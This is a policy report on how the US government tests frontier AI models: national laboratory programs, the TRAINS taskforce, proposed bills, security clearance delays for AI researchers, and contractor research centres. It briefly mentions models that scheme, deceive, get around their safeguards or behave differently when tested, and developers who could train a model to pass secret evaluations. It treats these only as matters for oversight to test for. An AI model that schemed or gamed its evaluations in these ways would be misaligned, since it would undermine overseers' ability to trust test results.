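The transcripts need the most care, but the biology policy is little help in handling them. If a participant asks the chatbot about a dangerous virus out of curiosity, the chatbot's answer could be hazardous even though nobody in the study works with that virus. The policy's definition depends on work with a biological agent, so the answer alone wouldn't bring the study under the ban. The team would have to rely on its own judgment and NIH's exceptions.

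Someone would also have to read the transcripts before release. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. With 77 people and 39 sessions, that comes to tens of thousands of prompts, and 60 percent of the participants also uploaded images. A team could search automatically for names and known pathogens but would probably miss some dangerous answers, which is a good reason to prefer vetted access over publishing an edited version.

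Releasing only the statistics would leave out a lot of useful information. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies are usually too small for formal significance tests and should instead collect detailed records of where people get stuck and how they use the model. In early trials at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a table of success rates would not have shown.

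### Whether withholding hides weak work

Critics object that nobody can replicate a study without its prompts and transcripts, and that claiming a hazard is a convenient excuse for withholding them. A developer whose model did badly, a funder whose expensive project found nothing, or a researcher who graded the answers carelessly could say that the details are too dangerous to release. Outsiders who see only the headline result can't tell whether the danger is real.

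The Los Alamos paper shows how easily an error can get through even in a small study. It reports that one person without AI succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, yet gives the total as three out of five, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. The AI group's final lead would be 40 percentage points if the total were two and 20 if it were three. Readers can spot the inconsistency because the paper gives the counts for each attempt, but they would need the individual records to resolve it.

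Supporters of withholding reply that vetted access lets independent experts do this kind of checking. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some evidence. Homeland Security News Wire reports that outside researchers from SecureBio and RAND analyzed the trial's transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong's team had reported a similar problem in the DNA-assembly task, where models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents.

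The second analysis affects how people interpret the trial. If beginners failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, a more knowledgeable chatbot might not help them much. If they failed partly because the chatbot was wrong, newer models that make fewer mistakes could help them considerably more. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but outsiders could examine both without the transcripts being made public.

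Vetted access works less well when the people who control it stand to lose from the results. A developer could approve friendly reviewers and turn away the rest. The funder can prevent some of this by giving the decision to a committee that neither the developer nor the research team can veto, and by requiring the team to deposit its files with that committee before seeing the results. It can also require researchers to register their main measures in advance, as Hong's team did, so that they can't quietly replace a disappointing measure with a more favorable one. The funder has to put these conditions in the award and in any agreement with the developer, because it has little leverage once the study is over.

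## How much AI safety research the US national laboratories do

NNSA's red-teaming of Claude and the Los Alamos insulin study both came from the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories. Supporters of giving these laboratories more public money for AI safety cite their supercomputers, secure sites and knowledge of weapons. Skeptics reply that the laboratories use AI mainly for science and the nuclear arsenal, so safety research would have to compete with older priorities.

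Separating three kinds of work helps to test these claims. A laboratory that looks for a better battery material with AI is using AI for science. If it checks whether tampering with the data makes that AI give wrong answers, it is testing the reliability of a tool. If it checks whether a commercial chatbot could help someone build a bomb, it is evaluating a frontier model for risks to the public. A press release might describe any of these as work on AI and national security, but supporters usually mean the chatbot test when they ask for safety funding.

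### The Genesis Mission

The department's main AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created with Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the program aims to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". It combines a shared platform of data, AI models and computers with 26 challenges that the platform is meant to help solve. The challenges include fusion power, water forecasting and a more reliable electrical grid. Most grew out of the laboratories' existing projects.

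The department awarded $320 million for the platform. In March 2026 it invited teams to apply for another $293 million to work on the challenges. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. Most of the Genesis money comes from the department's regular budget, including funds that laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. Some comes from a 2025 law that gave the department $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and gave NNSA $115 million. These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

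The White House also asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis. IFP reported in mid-2026 that the House had signaled it would not provide this money and the Senate was still deciding.

Genesis has a safety component. A Department of Energy presentation from March 2026 describes a Transformational AI Models Consortium, which writes reusable software for the teams working on the Genesis challenges. The consortium's own teams include "Safety and Security" and "Model Evaluation", as well as teams for AI agents and AI self-improvement. The presentation does not give the teams' budgets.

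Cybersecurity for AI-driven science is the closest to safety of the 21 topics in the $293 million call. If the department divided the money evenly, that topic would get about $14 million, roughly one large award, but nothing suggests an even split. Small teams must measure whether AI improves their research enough to justify a larger project, which tests usefulness rather than safety.

Neither the presentation nor IFP's account separates safety spending from other AI spending. The public can see roughly how much Genesis costs but can't tell from these sources what share goes to safety.

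Skeptics can point to the list of 26 challenges, seven of which focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One would speed up the handoff from nuclear weapons designers to manufacturers. Another would automate experiments at facilities such as the one at Los Alamos that takes X-ray movies of imploding mock materials. NNSA pays for the security challenges separately, so the $293 million call excludes them.

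Some of the seven would protect the public by using AI to detect a nuclear attack from sensor readings and intelligence, trace recovered radioactive material, or spot suspicious movements of material in satellite images. None would show whether a chatbot adds to nuclear danger. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law and AI, told the magazine that the department should spend some Genesis resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity, because faster science could also produce dangerous results. The skeptics therefore seem right about Genesis, which is overwhelmingly a program for using AI.

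### Testing the AI that runs infrastructure

Other laboratory programs do test AI, mostly for agencies and companies that want to rely on it. They focus mainly on adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail. For example, an attacker might alter a few sensor readings so that a model monitoring the power grid mistakes an overloaded line for a normal one.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER). GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* describes two of its tools. Lantern lets researchers evaluate adversarial attacks quickly and interactively. Photon, which CAISER was still preparing to release, would use high-performance computing to evaluate large numbers of models, including those in automated systems that protect infrastructure. Edmon Begoli, the center's director, said that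 people need months to assess a model, but an agency may want to deploy it within a month. CAISER's partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The article gives no test results from either tool.

Livermore's Mjölnir testbed, which the department announced in April 2026, is for the energy sector. Utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and researchers upload a model and attack it. According to Edwards (2026), in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*, the platform measures how likely the model is to:

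- behave incorrectly or unsafely
- expose sensitive or proprietary data
- perform worse when part of a system fails or an attacker gets in

Users can then compare models. Suppose one model forecasts electricity demand with 97 percent accuracy normally and 60 percent under attack, while another scores 95 percent normally and 90 percent under attack. A utility that saw only the normal scores would buy the first model, which is the worse one for a grid that someone might attack. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* quotes the department's promise of "apples-to-apples comparisons between models".

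Some of these methods could carry over to frontier models, since tricking a model into leaking data is similar to tricking it into giving dangerous instructions. But a utility can't upload a leading commercial model whose weights only the developer holds, so the developer would have to do it. The testers would also need different questions, because a test of resistance to tampered sensor data doesn't measure whether a chatbot can explain how to enrich uranium.

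Sandia, Argonne and Pacific Northwest also do AI work with some bearing on safety. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Sandia is developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. This is a use of AI for defense, but a laboratory that uses AI to support such decisions has a strong reason to test it first, probably in secret. Argonne provides computing for Genesis and is developing a service for running AI models. Pacific Northwest has a Center for AI that promotes safe and trustworthy use of the technology. In 2024 the center helped develop AI literacy training for several laboratories (PNNL, 2024). The training probably makes laboratory staff more careful, but it isn't research on frontier models.

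### The TRAINS Taskforce

The laboratories' broadest role in evaluating frontier models is through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, set it up in November 2024, when the office was still called the AI Safety Institute, and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

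- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- ten national laboratories, along with the Energy Department itself
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defense arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- NIH

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

Members lend experts and equipment, develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, and jointly assess risks and conduct red-teaming. Their work covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. A test of whether a model can help sabotage a reactor might therefore need a nuclear engineer from a laboratory and a network specialist from CISA.

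Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who represents Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on the TRAINS taskforce, said the taskforce lets experts evaluate models before companies deploy them. Nathan Hodas, her colleague on the taskforce, led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Both had other responsibilities at the laboratory, so a laboratory can belong to TRAINS without having a full-time evaluation team.

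NIST updated its announcement in May 2026, but the page lists no reports, benchmarks or models tested. Much of the work may be classified, and some may appear in the testing office's own evaluations without the laboratories' names. The number of national laboratories that joined, ten, doesn't show how much work they do, since one laboratory with 20 full-time testers could contribute more than nine that only send someone to a monthly meeting.

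### What the laboratories add

| Program | Who runs it | AI under test | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis challenges | Department of Energy | Mostly none | Using AI for science and defense |
| Genesis safety and evaluation teams | Models consortium | Models for the challenges | Making AI tools reliable |
| CAISER | Oak Ridge | Models for agencies and infrastructure | Making AI tools reliable |
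| Mjölnir | Livermore | Models for the energy sector | Making AI tools reliable |
| NNSA's nuclear tests | NNSA | Claude | Evaluating frontier models |
| Laboratory uplift study | Los Alamos | ChatGPT | Evaluating frontier models |
| TRAINS | NIST's testing office | Advanced models | Evaluating frontier models |

The laboratories evaluate frontier models, but few examples are known and their cost is not public. This supports the skeptics' description of the laboratories more than it supports their conclusion. An agency can pay a laboratory for a particular evaluation, just as it can pay a hospital for a particular trial, even if the institution spends most of its money on other work.

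Computing is probably the weakest of the three advantages that supporters cite. IFP notes that companies now spend far more on AI computing than the government can, and testing a model takes much less computing than training one. Ordinary commercial machines are enough for most evaluations.

Secure sites are harder to replace for tests that involve secret data. According to CSIS, Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, so at least one leading developer is willing to put its models on a laboratory's computer. If every company had refused, secret testing would have faced a serious obstacle.

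Weapons expertise is the laboratories' strongest advantage, but it is relevant to only part of AI safety. A warhead designer has no obvious advantage in finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and a university team could do that work without a secure facility. Public funders therefore have a good reason to buy nuclear evaluations from the laboratories, but a much weaker reason to spend their whole safety budget there.

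### Security risks from company partnerships

Testing commercial models at the laboratories requires closer ties to the companies that make them, and Genesis is already creating these. Companies in its consortium are expected to contribute computing power, technical expertise or other help, and they benefit in return from the Department of Energy's data and facilities. The department's list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It doesn't include Anthropic, although IFP had counted the company among at least 24 organizations that signed memorandums of understanding.

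CSIS warns that these partnerships give attackers more ways to reach sensitive data. The laboratories keep their classified weapons systems on networks with no internet connection, but much of the AI work around them happens on less restricted machines. Someone stealing a company's model from those machines might also find information related to nuclear weapons. The planned American Science Cloud would share laboratory data with companies and universities, so an attacker could steal it from the partner with the weakest security rather than from a laboratory. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts in this way against other targets.

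US officials could also misread an intrusion. If hackers tried to steal commercial AI secrets from a network near nuclear work, officials might think a foreign government was scouting the arsenal and respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary theft.

CSIS recommends checking the identity of everyone who joins the cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. According to the department's March presentation, the cloud's design includes access controls and secure enclaves, and a group of experts was working on a plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. The success of these measures will depend on the partners as much as on the laboratories.

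These warnings mostly concern scientific partnerships, but evaluations have a similar problem. If laboratories collected the weights of every leading model for testing, a single break-in could expose them all. The laboratories could reduce the risk by testing one model at a time, deleting its weights afterward, and using the developer's own servers whenever a test involves no secrets.

### Proposals for a larger role

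Several proposals would give the Department of Energy or its laboratories a permanent role in AI testing. The most ambitious is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have to start an evaluation program within 90 days of enactment, and some of the tests would be classified. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part, and violators would face steep daily fines.

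The bill covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Besides help with weapons, the program would look for many other risks, including loss of control, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and "scheming behavior", which usually means that a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The laboratories' nuclear expertise would help with only a small part of this, so the department would need to hire or borrow many other specialists.

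The ATOMIC Act is closer to the laboratories' existing expertise. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, want the laboratories to test advanced models for nuclear risks over seven years. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the tests would check whether a model can produce sensitive nuclear information, get around its safeguards, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. The bill applies to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. A small company that adapted a powerful open model would fall below this threshold, and could also fall below the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill if only the company's own training counted.

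*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the laboratories work with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The Department of Energy already sorts nuclear facilities by hazard in a similar way. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have to publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies and test whether their safeguards meet the requirements. The document names no author and describes the policy in general terms, without the text of a bill.

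Other proposals for government testing leave out the laboratories. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November 2026, would have the NSA review models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's view that private testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. That argument supports using cleared testers in general, of whom the NSA has plenty, rather than the laboratories in particular.

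Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write the safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the proposals on frontier model safety would give powers to NIST, the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a new agency. None of those proposals puts the Energy Department in charge.

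One reason to prefer another agency is that the Energy Department would be testing models from companies whose help it wants for Genesis. A laboratory that depends on a developer's models for its science might hesitate to report that one of them is too dangerous to release. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. As a compromise, the laboratories could test models for nuclear risks on behalf of another agency, which would decide what to do about the results.

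Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

The department could clear up part of the dispute without a new law by publishing each year how many frontier models its laboratories tested, how many people worked on the tests and how much the tests cost. Publishing these figures would not reveal how a weapon works.

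## Whether enough AI researchers can get security clearances

A classified AI evaluation needs people who understand language models and people who understand the relevant weapon or attack. Anyone who handles the secret parts needs a clearance. The laboratories already employ many cleared physicists, but cleared AI researchers are harder to find, partly because many people in the field aren't US citizens.

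### How a researcher gets cleared

If a national laboratory wants a machine-learning researcher who is a US citizen to do classified tests of models for nuclear risks, it must sponsor her security clearance, because she can't apply for one herself. The laboratory asks the Department of Energy to clear her for particular classified work. The department's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order now marked as archived, forbids clearing people to create a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for unspecified classified work. Under that rule, a laboratory couldn't have 20 AI researchers cleared in case a developer later offered it a model.

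She then fills in a long questionnaire about her past and gives her fingerprints. If investigators reject the package because something is missing, fixing it takes 12.5 days on average. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations, including most of the Energy Department's. It is also responsible for 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

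For this job, a trained Energy Department employee decides whether to grant a clearance, using national guidelines. If the investigation turns up nothing of concern, the employee must grant it. Illegal drug use or foreign connections can raise questions. If the department proposes to deny a clearance, the applicant can see the information it relied on and respond.

Agencies keep certain intelligence in "compartments" and certain projects in special access programs, and the owner of the information can set extra requirements for access to either. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists passing a polygraph test and having no foreign-born relatives as two common requirements. The second would exclude many American AI researchers who are immigrants or the children of immigrants. A researcher also needs a desk and a computer in an accredited facility.

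### Q and L clearances

The Energy Department has its own clearances, Q and L, because ordinary clearances don't cover Restricted Data, the nuclear-weapons information that is classified by statute. A Q clearance requires the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance, and an L is similar to a Secret clearance.

| Clearance | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Up to Secret | None |
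| Top Secret | Up to Top Secret | None |
| L | Up to Secret | Confidential only |
| Q | Up to Top Secret | All levels |

A tester who compares a chatbot's answers with nuclear weapon designs classified Secret needs a Q clearance, even though "Secret" suggests a lower one. Someone with a Top Secret clearance and an investigation less than five years old can get a Q clearance without another investigation. A tester who works only on cyberattacks would not normally need one, but might need access to compartmented intelligence.

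### Waiting times and the backlog

The table's official figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees federal vetting. The other figures are averages that DCSA gave to contractors' representatives, which the recruitment site ClearanceJobs published.

| Time from application to decision | Top Secret and similar | Secret and similar |
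|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Same measure, projected for April to June 2026 | 146 days | 82 days |
| Government's target | 75 days | 40 days |
| Defense contractors' staff, average of all cases | 243 days | 197 days |

The contractor figures are higher than the government-wide ones partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. AI researchers with foreign relatives or years of work abroad may well be in that tenth, so the government-wide figures could understate their wait. Contractors' Top Secret cases spent 97 days in investigation and 126 days awaiting a decision, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the delay.

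Older figures are less reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that much of the data agencies reported from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

DCSA's backlog fell from about 259,000 pending investigations in mid-2024 to around 100,000 in early 2026, but it has since grown. The Performance Accountability Council's main report shows about 121,000 for April to June 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000. Neither document explains the difference. The council expects the increased backlog to slow investigations in the coming months.

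### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 has changed

The government began reforming this system in 2018 through Trusted Workforce 2.0. The largest completed change is continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of criminal and other records instead of full reinvestigations every five or ten years. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Software now decides simple cases for 39 agencies; the target is 68.

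The fastest 90 percent of investigations for Top Secret and similar cases averaged 67 days in April to June 2026, down from 157 days three quarters earlier. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes having AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. The averages are still in months, so any reduction to hours must apply to particular steps or cases.

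Continuous vetting has also created new work. Cases that need follow-up after an automated alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Contractors complained that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new project, with no deadline for resolving it. The computer system meant to support the whole reform is due in 2028 instead of 2019, according to IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo*.

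### How many AI researchers are citizens

There is no official count of US AI researchers by citizenship, so the best figures are indirect. In the National Science Foundation's surveys, people on temporary visas have recently earned around 60 percent of US computer science doctorates. The rest include permanent residents, who can't get clearances either. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the Paulson Institute's former think tank MacroPolo, covers leading AI researchers at US institutions, using papers from a major 2022 conference. Of these researchers, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China.

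A first degree from abroad doesn't show that someone is still a foreign citizen. Many researchers naturalize later, so the share of citizens is probably higher among senior researchers than among new graduates.

The exceptions for non-citizens are narrow. Under the 2022 order, the Energy Department can grant a Limited Access Authorization to a non-citizen with rare skills that a mission urgently needs, if no qualified citizen is available. A senior official must approve the request, and the person must pass a Top Secret-level investigation. They can then see only information that the United States could release to their country. A British expert might qualify to see some nuclear information that the United States already shares with Britain, but a Chinese citizen would have almost no chance. In a 2004 guide, the department described the few people who had received such access as generally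 "world-class scientists".

### A staffing example

To see how waiting times and citizenship interact, imagine an agency with 20 vacancies for AI researchers in its first year of classified testing. The assumptions are:

- Every post requires a Q or Top Secret clearance.
- The agency finds 20 good applicants, of whom 40 percent (8 people) are citizens. This treats every new computer science graduate without a temporary visa as a citizen, which is generous.
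- All 8 citizens accept, apply on the first day and pass.
- They wait either 146 days (4.8 months) or 243 days (8 months). The first is the government-wide projection and the second is the contractor average, since neither source gives a separate figure for Q clearances.
- Nobody does classified work while waiting.
- No non-citizen gets an exception, and the other 12 posts stay empty all year.

With every post filled and cleared from the start, the agency would have 240 researcher-months for classified work (20 people for 12 months).

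| Researcher-months lost in the first year | 146-day wait | 243-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 citizens waiting for clearances | 38 | 64 |
| 12 posts left empty | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 182 (76%) | 208 (87%) |

The agency loses far more researcher-months to the empty posts than to the wait for clearances. Cutting the wait from 146 days to the government's 75-day target would save about 19 researcher-months, while recruiting three more citizens would gain about 22. If the agency could attract 50 good applicants with the same share of citizens, it could fill all 20 posts with citizens. It would then lose 96 researcher-months to a 146-day wait, or 160 to a 243-day wait.

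New employees can still be useful during these months if they have unclassified work to do. Many federal employees can start after a preliminary check, which took 24 days on average for the more sensitive posts from April to June 2026. The council estimates that about 80 percent of people can start before the final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data the previous quarter. Starting early doesn't give anyone access to classified information.

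### Whether clearances are the main constraint

People who blame clearances can point to researchers who want to serve but can't. At a House hearing in February 2026, Representative Kweisi Mfume, a Democrat, warned that the country couldn't keep its technological lead if it left its best engineers and scientists waiting for months or years. In September, the government's cyber defense agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

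But CISA was hiring to rebuild after staff cuts the year before. Faster clearances would have filled its empty posts sooner but wouldn't have prevented the cuts. Frequent changes at the top can also put off good candidates. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, has had three names since the start of 2025, and the White House reportedly plans to take three of its senior officials.

Pay is another obstacle. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, while leading AI companies can pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Civil service rules on advertising posts and ranking applicants also make it hard for agencies to make offers as quickly as companies do.

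The number of eligible people probably doesn't limit a small program. US universities award more than 2,000 computer science doctorates a year. At the 40 percent share, at least 800 go to citizens and permanent residents combined, though only some of these graduates specialize in AI. Even excluding permanent residents, if an agency can't recruit 20 citizens from several years of graduates, the problem is probably what it offers them. Citizenship would matter more if Congress wanted teams of cleared examiners inside every leading AI company, which could take hundreds of people.

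Most of CAISI's work is unclassified, so it could provide a useful comparison. If its unclassified posts stay empty as long as similar posts that need a clearance, pay, hiring rules or politics must explain most of the hiring problem. If the unclassified posts fill quickly, clearances explain more of it. Agencies could publish these vacancy times without revealing anything about the tests.

### How Britain's AI Security Institute does it

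Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, requires less vetting of most recruits at the start. In its job advertisements, the institute has required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. It has also stated a strong preference for people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, and has specified when a post needs more vetting.

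The next levels are Security Check, for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to top secret material. British vetting officials generally look for about three years of residence for the Counter-Terrorist Check, five for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Citizenship matters for some posts, but the institute has been able to hire Irish citizens, many Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans. An Indian researcher who has lived in London for six years could therefore join the institute and might qualify for Security Check, while a similar researcher in California would need US citizenship for an ordinary clearance.

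The British example also suggests that interesting work and early access to models can make up for some of the gap between government and industry pay. The institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is close to the US federal limit at recent exchange rates. British salaries are generally lower, however, so the same pay is more competitive there.

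### Ways to reduce the delay

Interim clearances let people see classified information before the full process ends. The Energy Department's 2022 order allows temporary access in urgent or exceptional circumstances, including one-time access to particular information. If an interim decision took 24 days, like the preliminary checks, each researcher could start classified work about four months earlier than under the 146-day wait. The risk is that investigators may find a serious problem after the researcher has already learned sensitive details, such as a weapon design. One-time access limits that risk and could suit an AI specialist whom a laboratory needs for a single test.

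An agency can also train people who already have clearances. Within the Pentagon, accepting an already vetted person in a new post takes about two days. A cleared weapons physicist who spends three months learning to evaluate language models would be ready before a new recruit with a 146-day wait. She would probably be less skilled than AI specialists at getting the best performance out of a model, so she would still need their help.

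Mixed teams can get that help from people without clearances. The uncleared group could build the testing software, find ways to get past a model's refusals and practice on harmless chemistry questions. The cleared group would then run the secret questions and grade the answers. NNSA and Anthropic divided their work in a similar way, with the government giving the company an unclassified list of warning signs.

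In the staffing example, suppose 12 of the 20 posts could be entirely unclassified. The 12 non-citizens could fill them, subject to export controls and the site's access rules, and the only loss would be the 38 researcher-months that the 8 citizens spend waiting. No other remedy considered here saves as much, but it depends on cleanly separating the classified work from the unclassified work. If the software fails on a secret question, the cleared group may be unable to show the people who wrote the software what went wrong. The rule on compilations could also make a collection of harmless test results classified.

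Clearing a few of the developer's employees would let them learn why their model failed and fix such faults. OpenAI said in January 2025 that some of its researchers with clearances would advise on safety when the national laboratories used its models for nuclear security. A company that is new to classified work also needs a facility clearance. According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a specific contract, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines its owners for foreign influence. DCSA aims to finish vetting the company within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90 percent of cases, but the employees still need their own clearances.

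Cleared company staff have a conflict of interest, since they could use the secret questions to train the model to pass. The agency could show them the faults and the overall results but not the full set of questions and answers. It could also keep a second set that nobody from the company sees, and check whether the model does equally well on both.

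## Federally funded centers and university-affiliated laboratories as hosts

An agency that can't recruit enough cleared AI researchers can give the work to an organization that already has cleared staff and secure buildings. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and university-affiliated research centers (UARCs) have both, and they hire and pay people outside the civil service rules. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* explains that the Pentagon keeps its FFRDCs outside government so that they can attract specialists the Pentagon can't. The document lists 10 FFRDCs and 15 UARCs. The Energy Department relies on FFRDCs even more, since they make up 16 of its 17 national laboratories.

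These centers still have some staffing problems. A new AI researcher has to wait for a clearance like any other applicant, and few centers can match the pay at leading AI companies.

### How a sponsoring agreement works

Each FFRDC has a sponsoring agreement with the agency that oversees it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the government's purchasing rules, says a center should meet a long-term research need that agency staff or ordinary contractors can't meet as effectively. The center gets unusual access to government data and companies' confidential data. In return, it must work objectively, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

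A sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* requires it to state the center's mission and whether the center may take outside work. Under the Department of Energy's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024), the operating contracts for the department's laboratories serve as the agreements. The Pentagon switched to a rewritten version of the regulation in February 2026, so its current terms may differ in detail. *FAR Part 35* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Schwabe, lists sections on the same main subjects under new numbers.

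A sponsor can give its center work without asking for bids. If the Pentagon wanted MIT Lincoln Laboratory to test a model, it could write a task order under the existing contract. This is quicker than a competition, but nobody else gets a chance to offer a better or cheaper test. These orders can be large. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave a $452.5 million task order to RAND's National Defense Research Institute, one of three FFRDCs that RAND runs for the Pentagon (Jamison, 2026, *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*).

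In exchange, an FFRDC generally can't compete with other organizations for federal contracts. It can work for someone other than its sponsor only if its agreement allows this and the private sector doesn't offer the same work. If an AI company offered to pay Lincoln Laboratory to test a new model for cyberattack skills, the laboratory would have to check its agreement and get its sponsor's approval. It might have to refuse because private testers already sell such evaluations.

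The conflict-of-interest rules cover people as well as organizations. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) bars the Pentagon from funding a center if one of the center's board members also sits on the board of a company with a Pentagon contract, unless the Pentagon has approved the center's policy on such conflicts. Several leading AI developers have had Pentagon contracts, so this could apply to their directors. DARPA (2022) also forbids an FFRDC or UARC from advising the agency as a support contractor while doing research for it.

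Written conflict-of-interest policies don't guarantee good practice, and sometimes the policies themselves are poor. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Avoidance of Conflict of Interest* (2007) reports that the Pentagon reviewed its centers' conflict-of-interest documents and found fault with some of them.

Sponsors also influence what the public sees. The Department of Defense has long required contractors to get approval before releasing even unclassified information about their work, unless the material is already public or the department has agreed to treat the project as fundamental research. Its centers' published reports therefore often carry a statement that officials approved them for public release. In its *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), the department promises to make scientific results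 available "as appropriate", which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

### How a UARC differs

A UARC is always part of a university, while an FFRDC can be run by a university, a nonprofit or a company. The largest UARC is the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which has its own site away from the main campus. APL's sponsor, the U.S. Navy, has an office that oversees security at the Navy's UARCs and handles clearances for their overhead staff.

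The table draws mainly on the purchasing rules and the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010).

| | Pentagon FFRDC | Pentagon UARC |
|---|---|---|
| Work without competition | Yes | Yes, normally averaging more than $6 million a year |
| Competing for other federal work | Generally barred, with an exception for some research programs | Usually allowed for science and technology, but not for development or production against industry |
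| Limit on the work | The mission in its agreement | A list of approved "core competencies" |
| Staffing | Congress caps the total at 6,053 staff-years a year | Outside that cap |

A UARC can be easier for another agency to use. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *UARC Ordering Guide* (2025) describes a contract with the institute that other federal agencies can use, with approval, for work within its approved competencies. An agency might therefore order an AI evaluation that fits those competencies without setting up its own center.

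### What the centers have found about AI

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system works as intended and resists attack. The five best-known centers have all published assurance work, though much of it concerns small or older systems.

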